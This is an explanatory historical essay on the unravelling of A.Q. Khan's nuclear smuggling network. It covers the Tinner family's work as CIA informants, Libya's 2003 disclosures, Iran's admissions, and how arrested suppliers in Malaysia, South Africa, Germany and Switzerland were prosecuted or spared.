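The judges concluded that the Tinners had helped the CIA mainly for money and in the hope of escaping punishment, rather than to destroy the network. The family appeared to have been afraid of what would happen if they refused, and they wanted money at a time when Tahir was not paying them properly. Broad and Sanger's European source had also said in 2008 that the Tinners had money problems, despite a considerable income from smuggling.

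The Tinners' long delay in reporting what they knew counted most against a nobler motive. They admitted knowing since 1998 or 1999 what Libya wanted the goods for. The judges asked why they had not told the Swiss or the Americans much earlier, and found their answers unconvincing. When the court asked Friedrich why he had not told the Swiss authorities about his work as an informant, he replied that the matter had been "in good hands" with the Americans, according to DW's *Swiss court ends nuclear puzzle* (2012).

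The judges inferred the motive largely from the timing of the work. They had few records and no legal help from the United States, and the defendants would not discuss the work. The judges' finding fits recruitment in 2003 much better than in 2000. If the CIA did recruit Urs in 2000, Tahir's later failure to pay what he owed cannot explain why Urs agreed, and none of the officials who gave the earlier date offered a reason specific to Urs.

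By the middle of 2003, the intelligence services had known about the Dubai hub and the Malaysian production for a year or more, which makes the fear easier to understand. Officers approaching the Tinners could have presented evidence that would have worried them. That evidence may have been part of why the family cooperated, but this is an inference, since no public account describes what the officers said to them.

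### Did Urs give away the shipment?

The court gave the Tinners little credit for their help. The plea bargain treated their work for the CIA as a mitigating circumstance, but the presiding judge, Walter Wüthrich, said they had refused to explain or prove that it contributed significantly to breaking up the network. The attorney general's office had said in 2011 that it could not satisfactorily establish whether they had helped to uncover Libya's programme, because the Swiss government had refused to authorise a prosecution of the offences involved. Both statements concern what could be proved in Switzerland, so they do not show that the help was worthless.

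In January 2009, a month after his release from custody, Urs himself told Swiss television that he had tipped off American intelligence in 2003 about a delivery of centrifuge parts for Libya. Searchers later took that cargo off the BBC China at Taranto. Dawn reported at the time that he was still waiting to hear whether prosecutors would charge him with a crime that carried up to ten years in prison, so he had an obvious interest in taking credit for stopping the shipment.

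He was also in an unusually good position to do it. According to the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), only Tahir and Urs were said to know of any arrangements to send SCOPE's parts on to Libya. The factory's staff knew only of a customer in Dubai. One delivery note carried the address of a Dubai firm called Gulf Technical Industries, but on Urs's instructions the goods went to another firm there, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. A machinist at SCOPE could have told the CIA that aluminium parts were going to Dubai, but Urs could also have explained what they were for and who wanted them.

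Some evidence supports his claim. In 2005 the German magazine Focus reported that investigators had found papers among his confiscated files which, according to an insider, "only make sense if they were written for an intelligence service" (translated by Arms Control Wonk in 2006). When the Times asked about the seizure, a former Bush administration official said that "the Tinners were a source". The official did not call them the only source, and other published accounts mention a British tip and satellite tracking.

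The way Urs left Malaysia is weak evidence that he was acting for the CIA. He left SCOPE in October 2003, the month of the search, and reportedly took his personnel file and his computer's hard disk. Ron Suskind wrote that the CIA had coordinated this with the seizure. But SCOPE's staff told the police that Urs had always taken back his drawings when a part was finished and wiped them from the factory's computers, supposedly to protect trade secrets. A smuggler who had just lost a cargo would also have had as much reason as a spy to remove the disk.

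The tip is believable whichever start date is right, because the parts left Malaysia in August 2003, two months after the contract. The date matters much more for judging the rest of the family's help. British intelligence knew by March 2002 that Khan was manufacturing in Malaysia. If Urs had been reporting since 2000, he may well have been the one who told the Americans. If the cooperation began in June 2003, the services learned about the factory some other way, and the Tinners helped only for the last few months.

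Samore valued the family chiefly for what they revealed about Iran, whose programme was much further along than Libya's. He told the Times that they had provided "the first indications that Iran had acquired centrifuges", but in the same article he also called their information "a confirmation". The second description is more plausible, since the CIA had heard in 1989 that Khan was supplying Iran. Confirmation from someone inside the trade would still have been very useful to analysts who had mostly circumstantial evidence.

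The family's papers may have been valuable too. *Fall Tinner* (2009), a report by the Swiss parliament's Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, states that construction plans for nuclear weapons had reached the Tinners through Khan's network. According to Swissinfo, the agents who visited Marco in June 2003 might have been able to see sensitive files, though it was unclear what they found. If they saw the weapon plans, the Americans would have learned, several months before Libya handed over its own set, that the network had such drawings to sell. A senior American official confirmed in 2008 that the United States had reviewed the family's material but did not say when.

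### The sabotage

Urs also told Swiss television that he had sabotaged equipment for uranium enrichment plants so that it would fail the first time anyone used it. He did not name the country it was meant for. By the 2012 trial, prosecutors were saying that all three Tinners had manipulated centrifuge parts intended for Libya.

The best evidence of sabotage comes from the equipment. IAEA inspectors who visited Iran and Libya in 2003 and 2004 found identical vacuum pumps that looked perfect but did not work properly. They traced the pumps from a German manufacturer, Pfeiffer Vacuum, to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. A European official said that experts there had made sure the pumps would fail. In early 2006, a power supply that Iran had imported from Turkey broke down at the Natanz enrichment plant, and 50 centrifuges exploded. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that someone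 had tampered with the power supply.

Broad and Sanger's sources said that the Tinners played an important part in this operation, but the article does not show that the family handled either the pumps or the power supply. Sabotage also may not have achieved much in Libya, which never had a working enrichment plant for a faulty part to damage. If the Tinners began tampering only after June 2003, they had very little time, because SCOPE's last shipment left that August and ended up in Taranto. The failure at Natanz did set Iran back, but only temporarily.

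Any credit for sabotage also has to be weighed against the working parts the family supplied. Mark Fitzpatrick of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, called the Tinners "absolutely central to the Khan network". Urs recommended the aluminium that SCOPE bought, and the court found that a workshop he ran in Dubai had made or finished valves and test modules that went to Libya. If the CIA was already paying him, it was relying on a man who was making parts for the programme it wanted to stop. The agency may have judged that a factory with an informant inside was safer than one it could not monitor.

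American officials acted as if the Tinners' help had been valuable. They vouched for the family to the Swiss government and pressed it for years not to put them on trial. A former senior official told the Times that prosecuting a key source would discourage others from becoming informants. But the CIA was also trying to hide its methods and its dealings with smugglers, so the lobbying is a poor measure of how useful the Tinners had been.

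### James Lawler's operation

James Lawler, a former CIA officer, has described other ways the agency infiltrated Khan's business. The Intelligence Studies Project at the University of Texas identifies him as the chief of the CIA's team against Khan and a specialist in recruiting foreign spies. Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025) reports that he discussed the operation with the Indian news agency ANI in an interview that appeared in November 2025.

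Lawler returned to CIA headquarters in 1994 to find ways to infiltrate and disrupt nuclear supply chains. He decided that to defeat proliferators he had to "become a proliferator". According to The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan’s nuclear network*, the agency set up companies abroad that posed as ordinary vendors of nuclear-related components and sold equipment it had deliberately damaged. No more than ten people at headquarters worked on this full time, with help from officers overseas.

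Lawler does not mention the Tinners. He once served in what he called a "beautiful Alpine country", but that was before 1994, at least six years before the earliest date anyone gives for Urs's recruitment. His account is useful mainly because it suggests that the Tinners share the credit with others. If Lawler's companies were doing business with Khan's suppliers, then some of the "penetration" that American officials praised was the work of planted agents, and some of the sabotage may have been too.

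His memory for detail is less reliable than his account of the method. He recalled that the BBC China carried "hundreds of thousands" of nuclear components, but the Malaysian police listed 25,442 pieces. He was speaking 22 years after the event about an operation in which he had played a leading part.

### The Turkish consignments

According to Tahir, the operation that stopped SCOPE's parts missed two Turkish consignments: Gunas Jireh's castings and dynamo, which were on the BBC China itself, and Selim Alguadis's electrical cabinets, which followed two weeks later.

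The Malaysian police had a reason to publicise this, because it drew attention away from SCOPE and towards suppliers elsewhere. But Tahir gained nothing by admitting that he had arranged a shipment himself after the seizure, so it is hard to see why he would have invented it.

If he was telling the truth, an informant at SCOPE or satellites that had followed one cargo from the factory would explain the pattern equally well. Both explanations are inferences, and none of the published accounts draws either one.

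The searchers may instead have opened Jireh's crates and seen nothing suspicious, since castings and a dynamo look much like ordinary industrial goods. The services may also have let the cabinets through on purpose. They were confronting the Libyans by then, and another seizure could have alerted suppliers they were still watching. The power supply that failed at Natanz had also come from Turkey, so somebody could conceivably have tampered with Alguadis's equipment as well.

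Still, the Tinners' limited view of the network could explain why the goods were missed. Between them they had access to the Malaysian factory, the workshop in Dubai and the accounts of the family business, which is more than most participants saw. They also knew there were people in Turkey, because motor housings finished in Switzerland went there for assembly. But Tahir arranged the Turkish deliveries himself, so the Tinners may not have known when a shipment was due to leave. They could have described their own branch of the network in detail and the others only in outline.

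The Tinners' help was similarly limited in identifying Khan's customers. In 2008, after the CIA had reportedly paid the family for four years, European officials still did not know whether anyone besides Iran, Libya and North Korea had obtained Khan's designs. Tahir, who dealt with all the main suppliers, saw more of the network than the Tinners did, as did the Libyans, who received both the Turkish and the Malaysian goods.

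## Why did the customers, Libya above all, disclose their suppliers?

In 2003 Libya was trying to repair its relations with the United States and Britain. Exposing its suppliers was one of the concessions this required, though Libya tried for months to concede less. Iran told inspectors about foreign middlemen four months before Libya's announcement, after traces of uranium had undermined Iran's earlier account, but the inspectors published no names.

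### Nine months of talks

William Tobey's *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (2017), a study for the CIA's journal, traces the talks month by month. Tobey interviewed nine former American, British and IAEA officials, five of whom had negotiated with the Libyans at length, and relied heavily on George Tenet's memoirs for the early stages. He interviewed no Libyans, and much of what he reports about Libya's motives is therefore the other side's inference.

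On 20 March 2003, the day the Iraq war began, a senior British intelligence officer flew to Washington with a message from Tripoli. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and Musa Kusa, the head of Libya's external intelligence service, had approached MI6 through an existing channel for discussing the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. They wanted to "clear the air" about Libya's weapons programmes and asked the British to involve the Americans. Within about a week, President Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, agreed to test the offer through their intelligence services. The CIA gave the job to Stephen Kappes.

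Kappes made little progress for six months. At a meeting in mid-April, Kusa admitted Libya had broken nearly every arms control treaty it had signed. He suggested it would give up the programmes, but he wanted a sign of good faith first and did not mention verification. Kappes replied that the United States would offer nothing until it could check for itself. Meetings in late May and August did not settle this. In early September, Gaddafi met Kappes and his British colleague at an office that American aircraft had bombed in 1986. He ranted for nearly fifteen minutes, then calmed down and said he wanted to "clean the file". He objected to inspections but thought "visits" by technical experts might be acceptable.

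On 7 October, a few days after the BBC China was searched, a British officer told the Libyans about the search and presented evidence that their centrifuge programme was still running. They answered that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. They also agreed to admit a team of American and British experts, who arrived on 19 October. The Libyan specialists who met the team said little. They appeared not to know who had authorised the visit, and some seemed to suspect that Gaddafi was testing their loyalty. The team won small concessions by packing their bags and threatening to leave. They still went home knowing that the Libyans were concealing much of the nuclear programme.

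In late November Kappes and his colleague confronted the Libyans with more evidence. During a second visit, from 1 to 12 December, the Libyans admitted that they had a nuclear weapons programme, had bought uranium hexafluoride for it, and had weapon design materials from Khan. They were still reluctant to say so publicly. Their draft statement for a meeting in London on 16 December did not mention banned weapons, and they made the announcement of 19 December only after six hours of argument and a telephone call from Blair to Gaddafi.

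### Which explanation fits the dates?

The Bush administration presented Libya's decision as a success for its tough approach to weapons proliferation. Some Libyan officials resented this, according to John Hart and Shannon Kile in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles*, a chapter of SIPRI's 2005 yearbook.

Libya approached MI6 almost seven months before the BBC China was seized, so the seizure cannot explain the approach. It probably did affect how much Libya revealed. Libya had not let American or British experts see anything before the seizure, and it agreed to a visit soon after learning of the search. However, Gaddafi had partly agreed to such visits a month earlier, so the seizure may only have hastened them. The most important admissions came in December, after Kappes had presented further evidence. The seizure therefore seems to have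 mattered mainly as one of several ways the two services showed Libya how much they knew. This is consistent with the American commission's finding in *Case Study* that the seizure was a critical factor in Libya's decision to open its programmes to scrutiny.

Saif al-Islam later described a different effect, saying that the Americans' discretion about the seizure had convinced his father that they did not want to humiliate him. But the Americans might have publicized it. Tenet recalled that John Bolton, then an under-secretary of state, planned a press conference to credit the seizure to the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led arrangement for stopping illicit shipments. Tenet thought the initiative had almost nothing to do with the seizure. Tobey believes that governments would almost certainly have stopped the ship without the initiative, but that it was easier because Germany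 and Italy had already joined.

The Guardian reported in January 2004 that some specialists thought the Libyans had revealed the shipment themselves, as a gesture of good faith. That would make the seizure itself a case of customer disclosure. But on 7 October the Libyans made excuses for the cargo, which would be odd if they had arranged its seizure.

Libya's wish for normal relations with the West better explains the approach. The United Nations had banned arms sales and air travel to Libya in 1992 because Libya would not cooperate with investigations into Lockerbie and the bombing of a French airliner. The Security Council suspended these sanctions in April 1999, after Libya handed over two suspects. It lifted them on 12 September 2003, after Libya had accepted responsibility for Lockerbie and agreed to pay $2.7 billion in compensation. That was more than a month before the first experts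 arrived, so Libya cannot have admitted them to end UN sanctions. But American trade sanctions from 1986 were still in force. In contacts that began in 2002, American officials had told Libya that it would also have to give up its weapons programmes and stop supporting terrorism.

Kappes thought the Libyans wanted access to Western education and investment in their decaying oil industry. He remembered being shown a modern clinic that stood idle because Libya lacked trained staff. He also believed they saw Islamic extremists as an enemy they shared with the West. Hart and Kile mention speculation that Gaddafi feared assassination by militants linked to al-Qaeda.

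Libya had wanted better relations for years. In 1992 one of Gaddafi's closest associates reportedly told a visiting former American senator that everything would be "on the table", including weapons. By about 1999, political analysts at American intelligence agencies thought renouncing the programmes would be a natural next step for Gaddafi. According to *Case Study*, they could not be sure he would take it, because Libya was still buying components.

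Libya's purchases are the main problem with this explanation. Libya ordered thousands of centrifuges after the UN had suspended its sanctions, when a government that cared only about reconciliation would have been cutting back. Gaddafi apparently pursued both reconciliation and nuclear weapons until the Americans made him choose.

The Iraq war probably affected the timing of Libya's approach, which, as supporters of the Iraq explanation note, came only days before the invasion. But Libya had been sending the Americans messages since 2002. The Libyans were also still making demands in April and May, just after Baghdad fell, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were mainly afraid of being invaded next. Robert Joseph, who led the American side in London, sensed that the capture of Saddam Hussein on 13 December weighed on the Libyans. It may have made them more willing to issue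 a public statement, but they had already admitted to the weapon design by the time the experts left Libya on 12 December.

Fear of attack could also have discouraged disclosure. Speaking about his book *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), the BBC journalist Gordon Corera said the Libyans suspected that the Americans and British would learn all they could, declare Libya part of the "axis of evil" and invade. He had talked to several of the negotiators.

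Libya's poor progress towards a bomb made the programme easier to abandon. Its prime minister, Shukri Ghanem, said the government had concluded that its weapons programmes consumed scarce resources and would have little military or political value. The American commission also thought that slow progress might have contributed to the decision. But slow progress does not explain why Libya acted in March 2003, since parts for the newer centrifuges had begun to arrive only the previous December.

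On balance, the best explanation for Libya's approach is that it wanted to end American sanctions and its isolation, and the coming war probably influenced the timing. British and American officers then presented evidence, including the seized cargo, that made a partial confession hard to sustain. This conclusion relies heavily on the accounts of people who had reason to be proud of the intelligence work, but the order of events supports those accounts.

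These motives gave Libya no reason to want Khan caught. It exposed him because Bush insisted on a complete declaration. Libya had not made its centrifuge parts, so it could hardly account for them fully without discussing where they came from.

### What Libya handed over

Libya told the IAEA that its nuclear programme involved 12 sites, four of which it had never declared. In January 2004 an American military aircraft removed two tons of uranium hexafluoride and the most important centrifuge parts. A ship collected the bulkier items in March, including components for thousands of centrifuges and a uranium conversion plant built in portable modules. The ship also carried machines for shaping metal tubes and 38 tons of maraging steel, a very strong alloy suitable for centrifuge rotors. The Los Angeles Times reported that Khan's network had sent Libya 500 tons of nuclear equipment.

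The Libyans handed over the warhead drawings and notes, which no longer carried identifying marks, in two plastic shopping bags. Libya said it had never used the drawings or tried to assess them, because it had nobody qualified. IAEA experts found no sign of work on weapon components at the facilities they inspected.

Little is public about which suppliers Libya named. Tobey reports that the Libyans identified Khan as the source of the weapon design materials, but he does not list the other suppliers they named. At the time, the IAEA reported only that the design had come from "a foreign source".

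Libya may not have been able to identify all its suppliers. The network had offered it a complete plant, so it did not need to know who made each part. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, reported in August 2004 that Libya had cooperated well but could not always document its activities, especially where foreign intermediaries had helped. Investigators still did not know where the centrifuge rotors were made. American intelligence agencies concluded from isotopes in the containers that the uranium hexafluoride had come from North Korea, but IAEA scientists thought the results fit Pakistan equally well.

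Libya also concealed some chemical weapons. After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the interim government found several hundred undeclared munitions filled with mustard agent.

Libya was nonetheless treated fairly leniently. In March 2004 the IAEA's governing board found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement, which required it to declare its nuclear material and facilities. But the board praised Libya's efforts to correct the breach and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The council imposed no punishment. The United States lifted its trade sanctions that September. Two months later, Gaddafi complained that Libya had not received proper compensation and said that other countries would therefore not follow its example.

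### How the Americans pressed Musharraf

Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, saw evidence against Khan before Libya had disclosed any of its suppliers. The Americans expected the seizure of the BBC China to warn Khan, so they approached Musharraf first. On 24 September 2003, Bush met him in New York and asked him to see Tenet the next morning. Tenet told Musharraf that Khan had sold some of Pakistan's most sensitive secrets. He showed him blueprints and drawings that the CIA had stolen from Khan, and listed the countries that had bought them. Musharraf answered, "Thank you George, I will take care of this." Tobey argues that treason was the strongest case to make against Khan in Pakistan, given his standing there.

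Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, took stronger evidence to Islamabad on 6 October, after the search of the ship. The Los Angeles Times reported that American officials showed Musharraf Libyan evidence before the announcement, but this cannot have included Libya's admissions about the weapon design until December. Tenet's and Armitage's evidence came from intelligence work and, in Armitage's case, perhaps also from the seized cargo.

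Pakistan was questioning Khan's aides by 21 December, but Corera dates the end of Khan's own career to a telephone call that Colin Powell, the secretary of state, made to Musharraf in late January 2004. By then, American and British experts were removing the equipment from Libya. Khan confessed a few days after the call.

It is unclear what Musharraf did about Khan between late September and December. He may have been preparing to act, or he may have hoped the Americans would not press him. Four months passed between Tenet's briefing and Khan's fall, and during that time Libya's announcement made the affair public.

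### Iran spoke first but named nobody publicly

An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. When IAEA inspectors first visited the enrichment site at Natanz in February 2003, one of them, Olli Heinonen, asked how Iran had advanced so quickly. His escort replied that it had used information from the internet. Corera recounts that another inspector, Trevor Edwards, had worked at Urenco in the early 1970s and recognised the centrifuges as identical to a model from those years. He also knew that Khan had been there at the same time. The IAEA therefore had reason to suspect Khan ten months before Libya's announcement, without help from anyone in Iran.

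Iran's official account was that it had begun the programme in 1997, had developed it from published information and computer simulations, and had never enriched uranium. Inspectors check such claims by wiping surfaces and analysing the dust, since even tiny particles can show the uranium's level of enrichment. At Natanz they found particles of highly enriched uranium, and on 11 June they gave Iran the results.

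If Iran had never enriched uranium, these particles must have arrived on equipment from a country that had. Iran could therefore keep denying enrichment only by admitting that it had bought parts abroad. The agency's specialists also told the Iranians that their centrifuges were an early European design, and that nobody could have reached this stage using only published sources and simulations.

Iran changed its story at meetings from 9 to 12 August. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), dated 26 August, Iran now said it had decided in 1985 to pursue centrifuges, received drawings through "a foreign intermediary around 1987" and obtained components both directly and through foreign middlemen. It attributed the particles to imported parts. According to a second IAEA report under the same title (2003), dated 10 November,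 Iran put the number of imported components at about 2,000.

The agency kept pressing Iran. Its board adopted a resolution in September, and Dawn's *Tehran has violated safeguards* (2003) mentions a 31 October deadline for Iran to prove that it was not developing nuclear weapons. In October, Iran showed inspectors its centrifuge drawings for the first time, provided a list of imported parts and admitted testing centrifuges with uranium gas. It also issued a joint statement with France, Germany and Britain, which the IAEA's *Proposal for a Resolution on the Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* welcomed.

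A Reuters report published by China Daily (2003) on 6 November said that Iran could not name the countries its centrifuge parts had come from. Four days later, the IAEA reported that it now had information about their origin from its investigations and interviews with people in the programme. It did not publish that information, but it planned to pursue the matter with several countries.

Iran's admission that it had used foreign middlemen came before the seizure of the BBC China and about four months before Libya's announcement. It is uncertain whether Iranian officials privately named Khan or Tahir that autumn. Iran's information probably helped to start Pakistan's inquiry, since Khan attributed the inquiry to evidence that some countries had given to international agencies.

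Iran released further details slowly. In January 2005 it showed inspectors a single handwritten page recording an offer from a foreign intermediary in 1987. According to the IAEA (2006), the offer covered a disassembled centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 machines. In November 2007 Iran supplied an updated chronology of its meetings with the network in 1986 and 1987, but the IAEA still did not know who had written the page. Libya was much more open with inspectors once Gaddafi made his decision. Donald Mahley, who led the American removal work there, said that the Libyans usually agreed quickly to requests to see sites and equipment.

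### Why Libya's disclosure reached Khan

Libya could connect Khan directly to the sale of a nuclear weapons programme. Its officials had negotiated with him in person, and it had the goods and the weapon design. Many of the network's suppliers knew only Tahir or a company in Dubai. The aluminium parts on the BBC China did not show who had sold Libya the whole plant, but the warhead papers were much harder to explain away because China had given that design to Pakistan.

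Iran's information was less damaging to Khan, partly because he had kept his distance from its first purchase. Corera found that he did not attend the 1987 deal in Dubai and received less than a quarter of the money. His representatives and several European businessmen were there instead, so Iran could describe the meeting truthfully while mainly implicating them.

The CIA had enough evidence to accuse Khan by name in September 2003, and some of it may have come from suppliers inside the network, such as the Tinners. But publishing it could have put the agency's sources at risk. Corera recalled that officials also worried about whether they could persuade other governments that their intelligence was sound and worth acting on.

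Libya's evidence avoided both problems, because Libya had publicly admitted its part and IAEA inspectors could examine the equipment. After that, Musharraf could no longer keep the matter between himself and the Americans.

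## Who talked only after arrest or detention, and how were they treated?

Libya's disclosures gave investigators in several countries equipment, documents and names. Over the next four years, members of the network who had kept quiet while it was running began to talk after police or prosecutors reached them. They talked too late to help expose Khan, who confessed in February 2004, but they helped the authorities find other suppliers and a large part of Libya's enrichment plant, which had never left South Africa.

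Governments treated these people very differently. One spent about a week in custody and another four years. The Tinner brothers, who had worked for the CIA before the exposure, were held longer than most of those who talked afterwards.

### Tahir's four years without charge

By 20 February 2004, Tahir had told the Malaysian police enough for them to publish their account of the network, but they did not arrest him until 28 May. Dawn reported that they arrested him under the Internal Security Act, which allowed the government to hold people indefinitely without trial.

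A Malaysian minister, Syed Hamid Albar, told parliament that Tahir had threatened the country's security and economy. According to Malaysiakini's *Tahir's arrest averted economic sanctions*, he warned that the network could have put Malaysia in breach of the NPT and brought sanctions on it. Detention without trial also meant that no court would examine SCOPE, which the prime minister's son partly owned. This may have been a reason for detaining Tahir without trial, though no official said so.

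Tahir kept giving evidence against others. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian's *SA’s nuclear bazaar* (2006) reports that he told German investigators he had handled $85 million from Libya, in a deal usually estimated at $100 million. His affidavit for the case against Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges appears in the Institute for Science and International Security's *South African Documents*. The Malaysian inquiry helped lead German prosecutors to Gotthard Lerch, although the IAEA had also told them about him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *German Trial Promises a Look Into the Nuclear Black Market*.

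Malaysia released Tahir on 6 June 2008. Syed Hamid, by then home minister, said Tahir was no longer a threat and that "we have investigated what we need to investigate", according to the Taipei Times (2008). The police would keep watching Tahir, and he could not leave the country for the time being. The minister did not mention Tahir's cooperation as a reason for the release or say whether investigators thought he was innocent. The United States imposed sanctions on Tahir in January 2009 and ended them almost 11 years later, after the US State Department considered his request to do so (*Consideration of Buhary Seyed Abu (BSA) Tahir’s Request to Terminate Sanctions*, 2019).

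### Meyer, Wisser and Geiges

Wisser, who ran Krisch Engineering near Johannesburg, spoke to investigators before he was arrested, but he denied the main accusation. When German police questioned him in August 2004, he told them that his company had "done no business with Libya", according to the Mail & Guardian's *Nuclear suspect had ‘no deals with Libya’* (2004). He then made a second voluntary statement in South Africa. His information seemed to have contributed to a police raid on Johan Meyer's company, Tradefin, and eventually to Meyer's decision to testify against Wisser, according to the Mail & Guardian's *SA links of nuclear ‘kingpin’* (2004).

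The police raided Tradefin's works in Vanderbijlpark at the beginning of September, nearly a year after the BBC China reached Taranto. They found 11 shipping containers holding about 200 tonnes of equipment. According to the Mail & Guardian, the South African charge sheet described the systems needed to run 5,832 connected centrifuges, including the connecting pipes, the controls, and the feed and withdrawal equipment.

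Wisser had told Meyer by text message to destroy the plant, but Meyer packed it away instead. Wisser's lawyer told the court that Meyer had refused because somebody had already paid for the goods. The plant was strong evidence against Meyer, but it also gave him physical proof to support his testimony against the men who had brought him the work.

Prosecutors charged Meyer with three offences but withdrew all the charges on 8 September, less than a week after his arrest, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Charges dropped against nuclear accused* (2004). They refused to explain why. VOA reported that Meyer's lawyer still denied that his client had any direct link to the network. The police arrested Wisser and Geiges soon afterwards, and by 16 September Meyer had agreed to be a state witness, the Mail & Guardian's *Nuclear director turns state witness* (2004) reported. According to the newspaper's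 report of the bail hearing the next day, he agreed in exchange for the charges being dropped.

Meyer could describe an earlier Pakistani order as well as the Libyan one. According to the charge sheet, Geiges first approached him in the late 1980s to build part of an enrichment plant for a client that Meyer later learned was Pakistan. Geiges returned in 1999 with the Libyan work, and in June 2002 Wisser arranged for two Libyans to inspect it. The group planned to ship the plant through Mozambique under a fake contract for water-treatment equipment in Jordan, signed by "Professor Tahir".

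Wisser did not plead guilty until 4 September 2007, three years after his arrest. He admitted seven counts, three about Libya and four about equipment for Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the mid-1990s. Under the terms given in the National Prosecuting Authority's *S v Gerhard Wisser* (2007), he received suspended prison sentences of ten, five and three years, and three years of correctional supervision, a form of house arrest. The terms also required him to cooperate with the authorities and give up €2.8 million and 6 million rand as the proceeds of crime.

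He had previously admitted to receiving a €1 million commission for the Libyan job. The size of the confiscation suggests he earned considerably more from the network, though some of the money may have come from the Pakistani work. German investigators, relying on Tahir, believed the Libyan commission alone could have been up to ten times what he admitted.

DW's *Nuclear Secrets* (2007) reports that the prosecutor cited Wisser's age, 68, and the wish to avoid a trial that could have lasted years. It adds that Wisser's promise to help investigators in South Africa and abroad may also have earned him a lighter sentence. DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia* reports that Geiges, who was seriously ill with cancer, made his own plea bargain and received a suspended 13-year sentence in February 2008.

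### Why Germany settled with Lerch

Swiss authorities arrested Lerch in 2004 and extradited him to Germany the following year. His trial opened in Mannheim in March 2006, but the court suspended it that July. A leaked US embassy cable, *German Court to Resume Trial Against A.Q. Khan-Linked Defendant Gotthard Lerch* (2007), attributes the suspension to a dispute over which court should hear the case and to unanswered German requests for foreign evidence. DW's *Nuclear Advice* (2008) blamed the Swiss government's shredding of bomb plans, but the Swiss ordered the shredding more than a year after the suspension.

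German prosecutors badly wanted Wisser's testimony. South African officials objected when German diplomats tried to contact him, saying his help to Germany might damage their own investigation. A German foreign ministry official told the Americans that South Africa had not answered eight of the ten requests for legal assistance Germany had sent since 2005. The South Africans also showed no interest in letting Wisser testify by video link. His promise to cooperate had helped him stay out of prison, but the Germans could not make use of his cooperation.

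Lerch testified in July 2008 and denied any part in Khan's activities, according to the US State Department's *Defendant Testifies On Relationship with A.Q. Khan*. Three months later he admitted helping to design and produce pipe systems for Libya's enrichment plant. On 16 October a court in Stuttgart sentenced him to five and a half years. The judges credited the 22 months he had already spent in custody, suspended another year because the proceedings had taken so long, and let him serve the rest on probation. He had to pay €3.5 million, roughly what the authorities thought he had earned.

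One of the prosecutors, Sigrid Hegmann, told American diplomats that the prosecution had settled because foreign governments would not help. According to the US State Department's *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal* (2008), Germany had made 15 requests for assistance, and only Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Malaysia had responded satisfactorily. The United States and Britain were among the governments that replied only in part or not at all. Neither explained why, but they may have been protecting the intelligence sources they had used against Khan. If so, their secrecy also helped Lerch, who had denied everything until late in his trial.

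Lerch's confession covered his own work and his long association with Khan. The cable mentions press speculation that he had passed information to intelligence services before the exposure, but gives no evidence for it.

### Khan and the people no court tried

Khan's confession barely counts as cooperating with investigators, because Pakistan never let an outside authority question him. Musharraf pardoned him, but Khan still spent about five years under house arrest.

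He withdrew the confession in 2008, after a new government relaxed the terms of his detention. Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* reports his new claims that Musharraf had forced him to act as the national "scapegoat" and that the Pakistani government had known everything. A trial in 2004 would have let him make the same claims in public, which may be one reason Musharraf preferred a pardon. When Pakistan lifted the restrictions in early 2009, the United States called the decision "regrettable", according to the Arms Control Association.

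Most of the others faced no trial. Albright and Rietz count half a dozen of Khan's main lieutenants and accomplices among them. They also name the former head of Bikar Metal Asia, SCOPE's directors and employees, several Libyans, and Peter Griffin and his son Paul. Some may have been unwitting suppliers who had committed no crime. A case in Turkey was still open in 2012, but few expected it to reach court.

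In January 2009, the United States banned government business with 13 people and three companies and froze the American assets of ten of the people. The US State Department's *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009) lists several people whom no court had tried, including both Griffins and the Turkish supplier Selim Alguadis. It also lists Tahir and Wisser, even though they had cooperated after their arrests.

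Neither the Tinners nor Meyer was on the list, although Meyer's company was. In a leaked cable, also called *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009), the department gave its embassies answers to likely press questions. They were to reply "We have no comment" if asked whether the department had left the Tinners off the list because they had been American spies. The list also left out other known associates of Khan, so the omission may not have been a reward, although it looks like one.

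### The Swiss case against the Tinners

The American campaign to protect the Tinners began as soon as the Swiss started investigating them in early 2004. According to Albright and Rietz, the campaign was also meant to protect the CIA officers who had worked with the family in Switzerland. In 2007 the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, barred prosecutors from charging those officers.

The council then secretly ordered the destruction of most of the evidence against the Tinners. Officials destroyed about 900,000 files from more than 80 computer drives. Albright and Rietz say the council was under American pressure, did not want to hand the records to the United States, and hoped the prosecution would collapse without them.

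Albright (2008), in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*, reported that some of the files contained plans for smaller and more sophisticated nuclear weapons than the one whose design Khan had sold to Libya. The Americans began asking for the files in the spring of 2006, after the IAEA told them about the designs. Albright concluded that the Tinners had apparently never mentioned these designs to the CIA, and he called their help "at best" partial cooperation.

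Despite the destruction, prosecutors recovered enough evidence to rebuild their case. Switzerland had already shared evidence with the IAEA and other governments, and copies kept turning up in Swiss archives. The council's secret order became public, and a parliamentary oversight committee criticised the council. Continuing to shred the copies would have been politically difficult.

Urs and Marco spent much of this period in custody. Swiss courts refused to release them because they might flee, perhaps with the CIA's help. Their work for the agency therefore probably prolonged their detention, even as the American government tried to save them from prosecution.

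The plea bargain of September 2012 spared the Tinners further prison. Albright and Rietz reported sentences of 4.2 years for Urs and 2.4 years for Marco, matching the time each had already served. A week earlier, the Associated Press had reported in Dawn that the proposed terms were shorter than the time served. Friedrich, who had spent five months in custody, received a two-year suspended sentence.

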